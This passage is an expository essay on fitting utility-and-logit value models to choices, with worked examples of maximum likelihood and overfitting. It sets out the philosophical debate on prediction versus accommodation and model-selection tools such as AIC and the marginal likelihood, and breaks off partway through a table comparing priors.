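# Overfitting and falsifiability in value models fitted to behaviour

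## What a fitted value model is

A value model is a mathematical description of what an agent cares about, with a rule for predicting its choices from that description. Economists fit such models to the choices people make when dividing money in laboratory games. Psychologists fit them to the choices people make while learning which of two slot machines pays better. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) fitted one to medical diagnoses made by large language models. Researchers use much the same procedure each time. They record the agent's choices, search for the numbers that bring the model's predictions closest to those choices, and interpret the numbers as values, such as how much weight the agent puts on other people's money or how much more it cares about a missed illness than a false alarm.

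### Utility and choice

The utility function gives every possible outcome a score. Suppose someone has to divide money between herself and a stranger. About the simplest function that lets her care about both is

$$u = (1 - w) \times \text{own payoff} + w \times \text{other's payoff}$$

where *w* is the weight on the stranger. At *w* = 0 only her own money counts, and at *w* = 0.5 a pound for the stranger is worth as much to her as a pound for herself. Below zero, she would pay to make the stranger poorer.

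Taken alone, the function implies that she always picks the option with the higher score. Real people are less regular than that, and may answer the same question differently on Tuesday. So the model needs a second part, a choice rule, and the usual one is the logit rule:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda\,[u(A) - u(B)]}}$$

If A and B have equal utility, the probability of choosing A is one half. It rises towards 1 as A's utility increases relative to B's. The precision, λ, sets how steeply it rises. At λ = 0 the agent chooses either option with equal probability, whatever their utilities, and at a very large λ she almost never chooses the worse one. Lower precision means more choice noise.

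The formula can be derived from what economists call a random utility model, an idea that *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models* (2015) traces to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. Each option's utility has a fixed part and a random part, and the agent takes whichever option has the higher total at that moment. Train (2009), in the textbook chapter *Logit*, describes the fixed part as known to the researcher "up to some parameters"; the researcher never observes the random part. If the random part follows a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve, the result is exactly the logit rule. If it follows an ordinary bell curve, the result is a slightly different rule, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes.

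Critics have long complained that economists simply assume this shape. Breitmoser (2018), in *The axiomatic foundation of logit*, argues that it follows from conditions on behaviour, including that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on the menu. Either way, the noise may come from slips of attention, considerations left out of the model, or a weight that drifts from one minute to the next. Fitting λ measures how much noise there is but does not distinguish between these sources.

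### Setting the parameters

The standard method is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. The table below shows six invented choices, with amounts in pounds and λ fixed at 1 for now. Option A always pays the chooser more, and option B always pays the stranger more. The last two columns show the model's probability for the option she took.

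| Choice | A (own, other) | B (own, other) | Taken | Probability at *w* = 0 | Probability at *w* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 2 | 9, 8 | B | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 10, 4 | 8, 7 | A | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 9, 3 | 8, 7 | B | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 10, 3 | 7, 7 | A | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 10, 1 | 8, 9 | B | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 8, 4 | 7, 7 | A | 0.73 | 0.45 |

In choice 1, at *w* = 0.3, option A scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 and option B scores 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 8 = 8.7. The logit rule converts this 1.1 difference into a 0.75 probability that she chooses B. At *w* = 0, only her own payoffs of £10 and £9 count, and the probability that she chooses B is 0.27.

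Multiplying down each column gives the likelihood of all six choices together, which is 0.0053 at *w* = 0 and 0.068 at *w* = 0.3, about thirteen times as much. A search over every value of *w* would find the highest likelihood at almost exactly 0.30. The 0.068 is the probability of the choices if *w* is 0.3, but it is very often misread as the probability that *w* is 0.3. In practice researchers add logarithms instead of multiplying because, as Wilson and Collins (2019) explain in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a computer may round a long product of small numbers down to zero. The two log-likelihoods here are −5.24 and −2.69, and the one nearer zero marks the better fit.

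In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, Charness and Rabin (2002) ran 29 small games with real people and fitted several utility functions to 903 choices between two divisions of money. Pure self-interest reached a log-likelihood of −593.4, and the one-weight function above reached −574.5, with a best *w* of 0.212. The gap of 18.9 means that the choices are roughly 160 million times more probable with the weight than without it. Spread over 903 choices, however, the same gap raises the typical (geometric mean) probability of the option taken only from 0.518 to 0.529, where a coin toss would score 0.5. The evidence that the weight differs from zero is overwhelming, but the model still treats most of what these people did as noise.

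### Counting the free parameters

A free parameter is a number that the theory leaves open and the researcher sets by looking at the data. In the example, *w* is one. Several other things also function as free parameters, but a reader who counts only the symbols in the utility function will miss them.

Precision, λ, is the easiest part to overlook. With λ held at 1, pure self-interest gives the six choices a lower likelihood than coin flips would, which is 1/64, or 0.016. Lowering λ to 0.2 raises the likelihood under self-interest to 0.017, slightly above the coin's, though the supposed values haven't changed. When *w* and λ are both fitted, the best weight is no longer 0.30. Any *w* between 0.20 and 0.25 gives the chosen option the higher utility in all six choices, so raising λ pushes the likelihood towards 1. At *w* = 0.225 and λ = 20, it is already 0.81.

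In many logit models each consideration has its own coefficient, and the data can then determine only the product of precision and coefficient, as Bierlaire points out in *Note on the scale parameter*. Researchers set the precision to 1 by convention, which is harmless as long as they interpret only ratios. Yamin and colleagues do this, and report how heavily a missed diagnosis weighs relative to a false alarm. In the money example the two weights have to add up to one, which already fixes the scale. Setting λ = 1 is therefore an assumption about the agent rather than a convention, and a wrong assumption would distort *w*.

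The estimates also depend on the form chosen for the utility function. If each further pound matters less than the one before, so that square roots of the payoffs replace the payoffs, the six choices can still be matched perfectly, but with *w* between about 0.16 and 0.22. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) estimates an explicit curvature parameter along with the weight. It uses the same formula for money shared with another person and for quantities of two foods, where the "selfishness" weight becomes a taste for the first food. When Charness and Rabin let the weight differ according to who was ahead, they got 0.42 for players who had more than the other person and practically zero for those who had less. Their single figure of 0.212 had averaged two quite different responses. Precision also nearly tripled, from 0.005 to 0.014 per unit of payoff, which raises the predicted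 chance of choosing the better of two options 100 units of utility apart from 62 to 80 per cent. Some of what had counted as noise was therefore a pattern that the simpler function could not represent.

A value model also has a list of outcomes, meaning the features of a situation that may enter the utility function. In one of Charness and Rabin's games, a player could give up 25 units so that the other person received 750 instead of 400, and 48 per cent did so. In another game the player faced the same decision, but the other person had just turned down an even split of 550 each, and only 7 per cent made the sacrifice. A utility function that includes only the two payoffs must predict the same behaviour in both games, whatever the value of *w*. Charness and Rabin added the other person's conduct to the list, with a parameter for how much misbehaviour lowers the weight. They also had to decide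 which moves were misbehaviour, and counted the other person's move as such in ten games. That classification affects the fit but is not counted as a parameter.

Finally, researchers decide which data to exclude. In *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome*, a study of a rare genetic condition, they dropped from the affected part of the task any participant who chose one option more than 90 per cent of the time or seemed to respond at random, and one whose reactions were mostly faster than 150 milliseconds. These rules are sensible, but they affect the estimates, since removing people who look random is bound to make the remaining sample look more precise. In the invented example, excluding choice 6 as a lapse of attention moves the best *w* at λ = 1 from 0.30 to 0.35. A rule written down before the data arrive does no harm of this sort, but often there is no such rule. *Choosing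 Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* (Yarkoni and Westfall, 2017) cites a survey in which 38 per cent of psychologists admitted deciding whether to exclude data after examining the results.

Wilson and Collins describe the extreme case of adding parameters, a model with one parameter per choice, each set to the choice the person made. It fits perfectly but contains no information about how the person decided or what she would do elsewhere. Ordinary value models fall between this and a model with no free parameters. The closer a model is to having one parameter per choice, the greater the danger of overfitting, in which the parameters fit chance features of the sample.

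### Summary, prediction, explanation

A researcher who reports a good fit may be making a descriptive, predictive or explanatory claim, and often doesn't say which. The distinction follows one that *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) draws between types of modelling.

The weakest claim is that the model summarises the choices. Someone who knows that *w* is about 0.3 and λ is 1 can roughly reconstruct the table of six choices from the options on offer, and with hundreds of choices these two numbers would be much shorter than the table. The claim covers only past choices, but it can still be false. The model with one parameter per choice does not summarise the data, because it is just as long.

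Prediction goes further, to choices that the researcher has not used to set the parameters. If the same woman can take either 9 pounds for herself and 2 for the stranger, or 8 for herself and 7 for the stranger, the model with *w* at 0.3 and λ at 1 gives a probability of 0.69 that she takes the second option. To test such predictions systematically, a researcher sets the parameters without some of the choices and then scores the model on those. These held-out choices are of the same kind as the rest, so success on them is evidence that the model predicts choices of that kind, but little evidence that it predicts choices in other situations. Charness and Rabin concede that their fitted values depend on the games they picked, although they had picked a broader set than any earlier study they knew of.

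The word "predicts" doesn't reliably show that a model has been tested on new data. Yarkoni and Westfall complain that psychologists use it freely for models whose fit they have measured only on the sample used to set the parameters. Shmueli reports that a search with Otto Koppius of 1,072 papers in two leading information-systems journals found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims, seven of which included proper predictive modelling or testing.

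An explanation is a claim about causes, in this case that the woman gave up a pound *because* the stranger's gain mattered to her. If that is true, she should behave the same way when nobody is watching. Someone who wanted the experimenter to think well of her could have made the same six choices, with the same best-fitting *w*, and then kept everything in private.

Charness and Rabin raise a problem of this type about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Models in which people dislike inequality closely fit the rejections of low offers. But rejecting an offer also punishes the person who made it. In most of the games earlier researchers had used, the same action both reduced inequality and retaliated, so the close fit was not evidence for one motive over the other.

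Success in predicting an agent's new choices does not establish what the agent values. Shmueli argues that a model's ability to predict can differ from its ability to explain. Measurements imperfectly represent the things a theory is about, and a model that is wrong about the causes can sometimes predict better than the correct one, typically when the correct one has more parameters than the data can reliably estimate. According to *Putting Psychology to the Test*, researchers in the explanatory tradition favour models that they can understand and that reproduce particular patterns of effects, while those in the predictive tradition judge models by their performance on new observations. A weight on the stranger's payoff is easy to understand, which makes it attractive as an explanation but does not show that it is correct.

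In nearly all of this work, researchers fit the model to choices they have already observed. The researcher picked *w* = 0.3 because it fitted those choices best, and she may have settled the precision, the form of the function and the exclusions in the same way. The question is which of the three claims a good fit then supports: that the model summarises the choices, that it predicts further ones, or that it explains them by what the agent values.

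## Whether it matters that the parameters were set after seeing the data

Suppose two researchers, Ruth and Tom, have the same value model of the woman who divided money with a stranger, with *w* at 0.3 and λ at 1. Ruth wrote down both numbers before the woman made her six choices. Tom assumed that λ was 1 and, after seeing the choices, searched for the *w* that fitted them best. Both models give the six choices a probability of 0.068 and make the same predictions about her later choices. Most people feel that Ruth has done something more impressive. Philosophers of science have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether a theory deserves more credit for a success like hers.

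The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts an early exchange between William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" but should not impress scientists.

In this debate's terms, Ruth's model predicted the choices and Tom's accommodated them. Most philosophers now draw the distinction by whether the theorist used the data to construct the theory, and they call data she did not use "use-novel". By this definition, Ruth's model would still have predicted the choices if she had set her numbers a week later without taking the choices into account. Philosophers once drew the distinction by date, which would mean that general relativity only accommodated the irregularity in Mercury's orbit, because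 astronomers knew about it well before Einstein explained it. On the usual account, though, he did not use the irregularity to build the theory, and the match seems to count for as much as a forecast would.

### Adjusting a theory to save it

Karl Popper complained that defenders of Marxist history and Freudian psychoanalysis could explain anything after the event. He thought that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it. He called a conjecture ad hoc if a theorist introduces it to deal with one difficulty and nobody can test it in any other way. Suppose the woman makes one choice far more selfish than the model predicts, and the researcher says that she was tired. If nothing else follows from her being tired, the explanation is ad hoc. If tired people also answer more slowly, the researcher can check her response times, and the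 explanation may turn out to be wrong.

Imre Lakatos allowed more room for adjustment. He described a research programme as a hard core of claims that its supporters keep and auxiliary hypotheses that they revise when predictions fail. A revision counts as progress if it leads to the prediction of a new fact, and the programme succeeds empirically when such predictions come true. In value modelling, the core might be that people weigh other people's money against their own, while *w*, λ, the list of outcomes and the rules for excluding data would all be open to revision. By this standard, changing *w* after an experiment is acceptable if the new value eventually leads to a prediction about something beyond that experiment.

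Tom's *w* is not ad hoc by Popper's definition, because it has consequences for choices the woman has not yet made. Elie Zahar, who developed Lakatos's approach, added another definition, under which a hypothesis is ad hoc until one of its new predictions has come true. Tom's is ad hoc by that definition. Popper and Lakatos would presumably both say that Ruth's model has survived a test and that Tom's has not yet been tested.

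Ronald Giere argued for this attitude. On his view, Tom's model was bound to fit the choices because Tom used them to build it. The choices therefore had no chance of refuting the model, and facts that had no chance of refuting a model are no evidence for it. Colin Howson, whose reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out, held that the choices did have a chance of refuting the model. In Tom's finished model, *w* is 0.3 and λ is 1, however he arrived at those values. The woman could have chosen differently, and the same model would then have fitted worse. For example, if she had taken option A in choice 5, the probability would have been 0.025 instead of 0.068.

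Howson also had a counterexample. Someone draws tickets from an urn many times, putting each one back, and finds that 30 per cent of the draws are black. She concludes that about 30 per cent of the tickets are black. She built this hypothesis from the data, yet the data support it very well. Douglas and Magnus (2013) say in *State of the field* that the view that only novel predictions can support a theory is no longer under consideration.

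The urn is a favourable case, however, because the person drawing tickets already knows that they come from a fixed mixture and that only the proportion is unknown. Nobody knows in the same way that the woman's choices come from a utility function with a constant weight.

### Support for a version and support for the theory

John Worrall bases his account of evidence on this difference. His stock example is the wave theory of light, which does not specify the wavelength of any particular light. When light from a sodium lamp passes through two slits, it makes a pattern of bright and dark bands, from which a physicist can calculate the wavelength. The bands then support the claim that sodium light has this wavelength, but only for someone who already has reason to think that light is a wave. Worrall calls this conditional support, and it adds no evidence for the wave theory itself. If the physicist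 then uses the wavelength to correctly predict the pattern from a single slit, the new pattern supports the wave theory as well as the claim about the wavelength, because she did not need that pattern to set the wavelength.

On Worrall's account, the six choices support the claim that *w* is about 0.3 if the woman has a utility function of this form, but not the claim that she has such a function. Researchers seldom state this condition when they publish estimates. A reader who learns that someone puts a weight of 0.3 on other people's money will usually take it as a discovery about that person, although the researcher may have assumed the form of the function and measured only the weight.

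On Worrall's mature view, the support that data give a model depends on whether the theorist *needed* them to set the parameter, not on whether she used them. This does not always favour Ruth. Suppose the woman had made 200 similar choices the year before and Ruth got 0.3 from those. The six new choices then support the general form of her model as well as the number. But they do the same for Tom's model, even if he never looked at the older choices, because those would have been enough to set *w*. And if Ruth guessed 0.3, Worrall's account seems to give her no more credit than Tom. Votsis, in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, regards Worrall's account as the most sophisticated version of the view that prediction counts for more, though he finds faults in it.

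### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians measure support for a hypothesis by how much the data raise its probability, and the calculation does not depend on when anyone thought of the hypothesis. John Maynard Keynes called the peculiar virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some reason for it, and that this reason is why their hypotheses deserve more confidence. If Ruth guessed the value 0.3, she was lucky, but if she took it from an earlier study, that study is evidence that Tom can cite too.

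A model with enough free parameters can fit anything, so this seems too lenient on Tom. Bayesians answer that the probabilities already account for this flexibility. "The utility function has this form and *w* is 0.3" is a stronger claim than "the utility function has this form", so, as Howson points out, it is less probable from the start. We also have to judge a theory that leaves *w* open by the average probability it gives to the choices across all the values it allows, weighted by how plausible each value was beforehand. The table gives this average for the six choices, with λ at 1 and all the allowed values of *w* equally plausible.

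| Hypothesis | Probability of the six choices | Ratio to coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| *w* is 0.3 | 0.068 | 4.4 |
| *w* is 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 | 0.038 | 2.4 |
| *w* is any multiple of 0.1 from 0 to 1 | 0.022 | 1.4 |
| One parameter per choice | 0.016 | 1.0 |

A theory that implied from the start that *w* was 0.3 would do 4.4 times as well as coin flips. Leaving *w* open between 0 and 0.5 cuts the ratio to 2.4, and extending the range to 1 cuts it to 1.4. The model with one parameter per choice has 64 possible settings, only one of which matches what the woman did, so it does no better than a coin. Tom can't claim the 4.4 for his general theory because 0.3 turned out to be the best value, and Ruth can't claim it either if she only guessed.

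These figures also count against a "no-double-counting" rule that Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, attribute to Worrall. Under this rule, data used to set a parameter cannot also support the general theory. When *w* is left open between 0 and 0.5, the six choices raise the probability that *w* is 0.3, given the theory, from 17 to 30 per cent, and they also favour the theory as a whole over coin flips.

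Steele and Werndl's main example is a climate study that used humidity records from 1973 to 2003 to estimate how strongly the atmosphere had responded to natural and to human influences. Both estimates differed significantly from zero, so the same records that set the two parameters also counted against a model with only natural influences.

The rule holds in some cases. Steele and Werndl take two formulas, each with three unknown parameters and no noise, and give every combination of parameter values the same initial probability. Three data points settle the parameters in both formulas without making either formula more probable than the other. A fourth point, with an observed value of 10, matches one formula exactly and refutes the other, which predicts about 11.1. The first three points therefore only set the parameters, and the fourth only tests the formulas. The data can't be divided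 this way for a value model with a logit rule, because every choice has some probability under every parameter setting. No choice rules a setting out, and each new choice keeps shifting the estimate.

Steele and Werndl discuss a more charitable reading by Schurz, who thinks that Worrall's examples all involve theories that could have been fitted equally well to any possible data. The rule is correct for those theories, including the model with one parameter per choice. Most value models are less flexible, so their fit can be some evidence for them.

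How strongly the choices support Tom's model depends on which parameter values were plausible beforehand, and this dependence is the weakest part of the Bayesian answer. If Tom looks at the choices and then declares that only 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 were ever plausible, his ratio rises from 2.4 to 3.7. The formula doesn't include when he decided this, but a reader judging whether to believe his starting probabilities will want to know. Coin-flipping is also a weak rival. A model in which the woman wants to look generous might fit these choices just as well, in which case they would not favour Tom's model over it.

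### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, agrees that using data twice is sometimes harmless, but for a different reason. In *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts* (2014), she proposes that data are good evidence for a hypothesis if they fit it and the procedure would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. She calls such a test severe.

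She tells a story about a dent in her 1976 Camaro. Searchers near the scene of the accident found a car whose tail fin matched the dent, and the police had its driver come back and reverse into the Camaro again. The fin fitted perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. The dent was used both to find the driver and as evidence against him, but it was still excellent evidence because the wrong car was very unlikely to match.

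Her opposite case is Immanuel Velikovsky, who believed that catastrophes had struck the ancient world. If a culture that kept records had no record of them, he said it had suffered collective amnesia. He could explain away any culture's missing records like this, whether or not anybody there had forgotten anything.

Mayo thinks Giere confuses two statements. Tom's procedure will produce a well-fitting *w* whatever the choices are, but it doesn't follow that it will produce a well-fitting *w* whether or not that *w* is correct. Someone who averages a class's test scores will always report an average that fits the scores, but it will be false only if her arithmetic is wrong.

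On this account, Tom has better evidence for some of his model's claims than for others. Assuming that λ is 1, six choices give a rough 95 per cent interval for *w* of 0.04 to 0.60. Such intervals miss the true value about one time in twenty if the rest of the model is right. Tom therefore has fairly good evidence that the woman gives the stranger some weight, but poor evidence that the weight is 0.3 rather than 0.2 or 0.4. Ruth's evidence for 0.3 is just as poor, even though she named the number in advance, because the choices would have been nearly as probable if the weight were 0.2 or 0.4. Neither researcher has severely tested the form of the utility function, because the search would also have returned a best *w* for someone who only wanted to impress the experimenter.

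How Tom arrived at his model would matter to Mayo if he had done more than search for one number. A researcher who tests 20 unrelated factors has a better than even chance of finding at least one correlation that passes the usual threshold for significance. Tom would have a similar problem if he had tried 20 utility functions and reported only the winner. His problem would be worse if he had kept asking the woman for more choices until the interval for *w* excluded zero, because, as Mayo points out, this method is certain to exclude zero eventually, even when the true value is zero. She admits that for many ways of using data twice, statisticians have no general method of calculating how much severity is lost.

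### What a reader cannot see

Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, fits her theory to it, and then publicly predicts the result she has already seen. She repeats the experiment and gets the same result. Most people would call her dishonest. But if a result supports a theory equally whether the theory predicted it or was fitted to it, she has lied only about something incidental to the theory's support.

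One explanation of why the lie matters is that readers use a prediction to judge things they cannot inspect, such as the quality of the scientist's methods. Patrick Maher, a Bayesian, compares two people. One watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. The other announces all hundred results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Almost anyone would trust the second person more about the last toss, because her record is overwhelming evidence that she has some reliable method.

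Marc Lange replied that the difference disappears if the 99 tosses alternate strictly between heads and tails, because the onlooker can then see the pattern too. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), Worrall rejects Lange's diagnosis and argues that his own account handles both versions.

Ruth's success is much weaker evidence about her method. If she had picked one of the six values from 0 to 0.5 at random, she would have had a one in six chance of picking 0.3. By Lange's reasoning, the comparison does little to undermine Tom's model anyway, because the model is a simple rule that applies to every choice.

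Peter Lipton's explanation is that theorists may fudge, meaning that they distort a theory to make it fit the data. Chemists once believed that burning substances gave off a material called phlogiston. When they found that some substances gained weight in burning, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. In principle, a reader can see that such a proposal fits poorly with everything else she knows, and then she doesn't need to know when it was made. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Lipton's argument, scientists are imperfect judges of their own fudges and may sincerely find them natural. A prediction can't involve this kind of fudging, because there is not yet a result to accommodate.

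Researchers have plenty of room to fudge a value model, mostly through choices they don't count as parameters. For example, Charness and Rabin classified some of the other player's moves as misbehaviour, and a reader would find those judgements hard to check. If Tom had made a dozen such judgements after seeing the choices, Lipton's argument would justify trusting Ruth's model more. The model in the example has one weight and no special cases, so there is little reason to suspect fudging.

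Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, observes that prediction can introduce bias too, because a scientist who has announced a prediction has a motive to make the data agree with it. She may invent results or leave out inconvenient ones, perhaps without realising it. A scientist who intends to fit the hypothesis to the data has no such motive, so accommodated data are more likely to be accurate, other things being equal. A hypothesis gains more support from data that are more likely to be accurate.

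Dellsén cites an analysis of surveys in which 2 per cent of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data and 14 per cent said they knew of colleagues who had done so. He also discusses Gregor Mendel, whose theory of inheritance predicted a ratio of 3 to 1 between two kinds of pea. Mendel reported 3.01 to 1. The statistician R. A. Fisher concluded that someone had falsified the data from most of Mendel's experiments.

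In the money example, leaving out just the sixth choice raises the best *w* to 0.35. A researcher who had publicly predicted that figure would have a reason to call the choice a lapse of attention. Tom lacks that reason because he predicted no number, but he may want to show that people care about strangers, which would give him a motive to drop selfish choices whatever he thinks about the exact weight. Dellsén's argument therefore gives more support to the estimate of *w* than to the theory behind it.

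Dellsén accepts that the advantage disappears if the reader gathered the data herself, and that prediction may have advantages of its own. He sees no general way to tell which side gains more.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, attribute the suspicion of accommodation (fitting a theory to data already seen) to the risk of overfitting. They suggest that accommodation is defective only when nothing in the method guards against overfitting.

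Their characters are Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator, who end up with the same data. Penny bases her theory on part of the data and then predicts the rest accurately. Annie has all of it before she starts, and builds her theory to fit. Whether Penny's theory is the better bet for future data depends on what else is known:

- If the two women propose the same theory, it will do equally well whoever proposed it.
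- If the theories differ but a reader can examine both, she can score each one on its fit, with a deduction for every free parameter, and need not ask who predicted what.
- If she does not know what the theories are or how the women arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit. Annie's close fit is not.

Ruth and Tom have the same model, so Hitchcock and Sober would give them equal credit. But a reader who knew only that each researcher had "a model that matches the choices" would be right to prefer Ruth's.

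A researcher can use the same data to guard against overfitting and to set a model's parameters. Steele and Werndl describe cross-validation, in which she leaves out one data point, fits the model to the others and measures its error on the omitted point. She repeats this for every point, then refits the model to all of them. In their example with six data points, the average error was 19.0 for a formula with two variables and 13.8 for a formula with one, although the two-variable formula fitted the full set more closely. The omitted point is use-novel in each test, even though it also helps to set the final parameters.

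Hitchcock and Sober give an example of harmless accommodation. Marsha measures her desk with a tape, reads 150 centimetres, and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. They also used the example against Mayo, arguing that Marsha's procedure always yields a width that fits the reading and so ought to fail Mayo's test of severity. Mayo replied that if the desk were not about 150 centimetres wide, a reliable tape would very rarely have led Marsha to say it was.

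Douglas and Magnus think the desk example shows how limited Hitchcock and Sober's argument is. Marsha infers a real width from a noisy reading, but the width of a desk is not a theory. Tom's estimate is partly like Marsha's. At *w* = 0.3, the woman will usually give up a pound if the stranger gains more than about £2.33. With enough choices and a guard against overfitting, Tom could establish that this is a stable pattern in her behaviour, but her motive would still be an open question.

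## Overfitting and how to correct for it

Tom chose the weight that made the woman's six choices most probable. Some of those choices may have been accidents, and on another day she might have kept the extra pound in choice 1. His search treats accidents and preferences alike, so the best-fitting weight reflects both, and his model will usually match those six choices better than it matches her next ones. For simple models, statisticians can calculate the size of this difference, and they have several ways of correcting for it.

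### The gap between fit and prediction

Suppose a researcher predicts how much money people give away by adding up several considerations, each multiplied by its own coefficient. Suppose too that the world really works like this, apart from random noise with variance *s*². She has *n* observations and sets *k* coefficients by least squares, which means choosing the values that make the squared errors as small as possible. With the true coefficients, her average squared error would be *s*² on any data. With estimated ones, the expected error is

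$$s^2\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\ \text{on the data used} \qquad\text{and}\qquad s^2\left(1+\frac{k}{n}\right)\ \text{on fresh data}$$

where fresh data means new outcomes, with new noise, for the same situations. Yaser Abu-Mostafa gives both formulas in his lecture slides on linear regression. With 50 observations and 10 coefficients, the error is 0.8*s*² on the data used and 1.2*s*² on fresh data, half as large again. The fitted model seems to do better than the true coefficients would, and in fact does worse. With 500 observations the two figures are 0.98*s*² and 1.02*s*², and the problem has almost gone.

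Both formulas contain *k*/*n* because small errors in the estimated coefficients move the predictions away from their correct values by an average squared distance of *s*²*k*/*n*. In fresh data, this adds to the error from the new noise. In the old data, the predictions have moved towards the noisy observations that the researcher compares them with, so the error shrinks by the same amount.

The University of Michigan's *Degrees of freedom in (statistical) learning*, a set of course notes, derives the gap from a more general formula by the statistician Bradley Efron, who called it "optimism":

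$$\text{optimism} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{cov}(y_i,\hat{y}_i)$$

Here *y* is an observed outcome and *ŷ* is the model's prediction of it. The covariance measures how much each prediction varies with its own observation. For least squares the formula gives 2*s*²*k*/*n*, or 0.4*s*² in the example.

Ruth wrote down her numbers before the woman chose, so her predictions could not depend on the noise in the choices. On average, the fit of a model like hers equals its accuracy on new choices of the same kind, while the fit of a model like Tom's is better than its accuracy on new choices.

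### Akaike's criterion

A value model predicts probabilities, so researchers usually score it by log-likelihood instead of squared error. In a large sample, if the form of the model is right, fitting *k* parameters raises the log-likelihood of the data used by about *k*/2 above what the true parameters would give. On a fresh sample of the same size, the fitted parameters do about *k*/2 worse than the true ones. The gap is therefore *k*, and in 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed a criterion that corrects for it:

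$$\text{AIC} = -2\times\text{log-likelihood} + 2k$$

A lower Akaike information criterion (AIC) is better. Comparing models by AIC is the same as comparing their log-likelihoods after subtracting one unit for each free parameter. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto present AIC as the large-sample counterpart of the squared-error correction.

An agent faces the same choice 20 times and picks option A 12 times. One model treats the agent as indifferent, which fixes the probability of A at 0.5. Another leaves that probability free, and its best-fitting value is 0.6. Any exact sequence of 20 choices is improbable, so both likelihoods are tiny, at 0.95 in a million for the fixed model and 1.43 in a million for the free one. The free model always fits at least as well, because 0.5 is one of the values it allows. The log-likelihoods are −13.86 for the fixed model and −13.46 for the free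 one. Subtracting 1 for the free parameter lowers the free model's score to −14.46, so the fixed model scores higher. The free model would have scored higher if the agent had picked A at least 14 times.

Akaike's criterion estimates how accurately a model will predict after someone has fitted it to a sample of this size, not whether it is true. It can therefore favour the model that fixes the probability of A at 0.5 even when the agent is not indifferent. Suppose the true probability is 0.55. The fixed model is false, but it is wrong by only 0.05, whereas an estimate from 20 choices is typically wrong by about 0.11. The fixed model has a lower average squared error than the estimate unless the true probability is above about 0.61 or below about 0.39.

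Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought the criterion into philosophy in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994). Philosophers had generally held that data cannot determine the form of a curve, and that the choice must come from prior probabilities, background theory or a taste for simplicity. Forster and Sober replied that data can guide the choice, because it can be used to estimate how accurately each form will predict. On their account, preferring simple theories has a practical justification. *Simplicity in Model Selection* calls their paper "quite a revelation", because philosophers had tended to treat simplicity as a matter of deep insight, whereas the paper introduced it through a mechanical rule.

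In Charness and Rabin's games, adding a weight on the other person's money raised the log-likelihood by 18.9, so subtracting 1 for the extra parameter makes no practical difference. The deduction matters when the gain is small or when a researcher adds dozens of parameters. It is approximate, and tends to be too small when *k* is a sizeable fraction of *n*. It also doesn't account for decisions that Tom does not count as parameters, such as which data to exclude.

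### The marginal likelihood

Bayesians judge a theory with a free parameter by a weighted average called the marginal likelihood. The weights are the starting plausibilities of the parameter's values, called the prior.

If every probability of A between 0 and 1 was equally plausible before the data, the free model's marginal likelihood, which averages over those probabilities, is 0.38 in a million for the 20 choices. The fixed model has nothing to average over and stays at 0.95 in a million, so the data favour it by about 2.5 to 1. The free model's average likelihood is 26 per cent of its maximum. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) calls this 26 per cent ratio the Occam factor and explains it as roughly the width of the range that still looks plausible after the data divided by the width of the range allowed before.

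The marginal likelihood is also the product of the probabilities a model gives to each choice, based on the choices before it. Before the first choice, the free model gives A a probability of one half. If the agent picks A, the model gives A a probability of two thirds for the second choice. Multiplying the probabilities it gives to all 20 of the agent's choices yields the same 0.38 in a million. The free model scores badly because it starts with no information about the agent's habits, and its poor early predictions remain in the product.

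How much the prior matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. The table compares four priors for the free model, with precision set to 1. Two are priors on the probability of A, and two are on the difference in utility between the options.

| Prior, uniform over the range | Odds from the 20 choices | Predicted probability of A next time |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A from 0.5 to 0.7 | 1.3 to 1 for the free model | 0.60 |
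| Probability of A from 0 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 for the fixed model | 0.59 |
| Utility difference from −10 to 10 | 12 to 1 for the fixed model | 0.60 |
| Utility difference from −100 to 100 | 115 to 1 for the fixed model | 0.60 |

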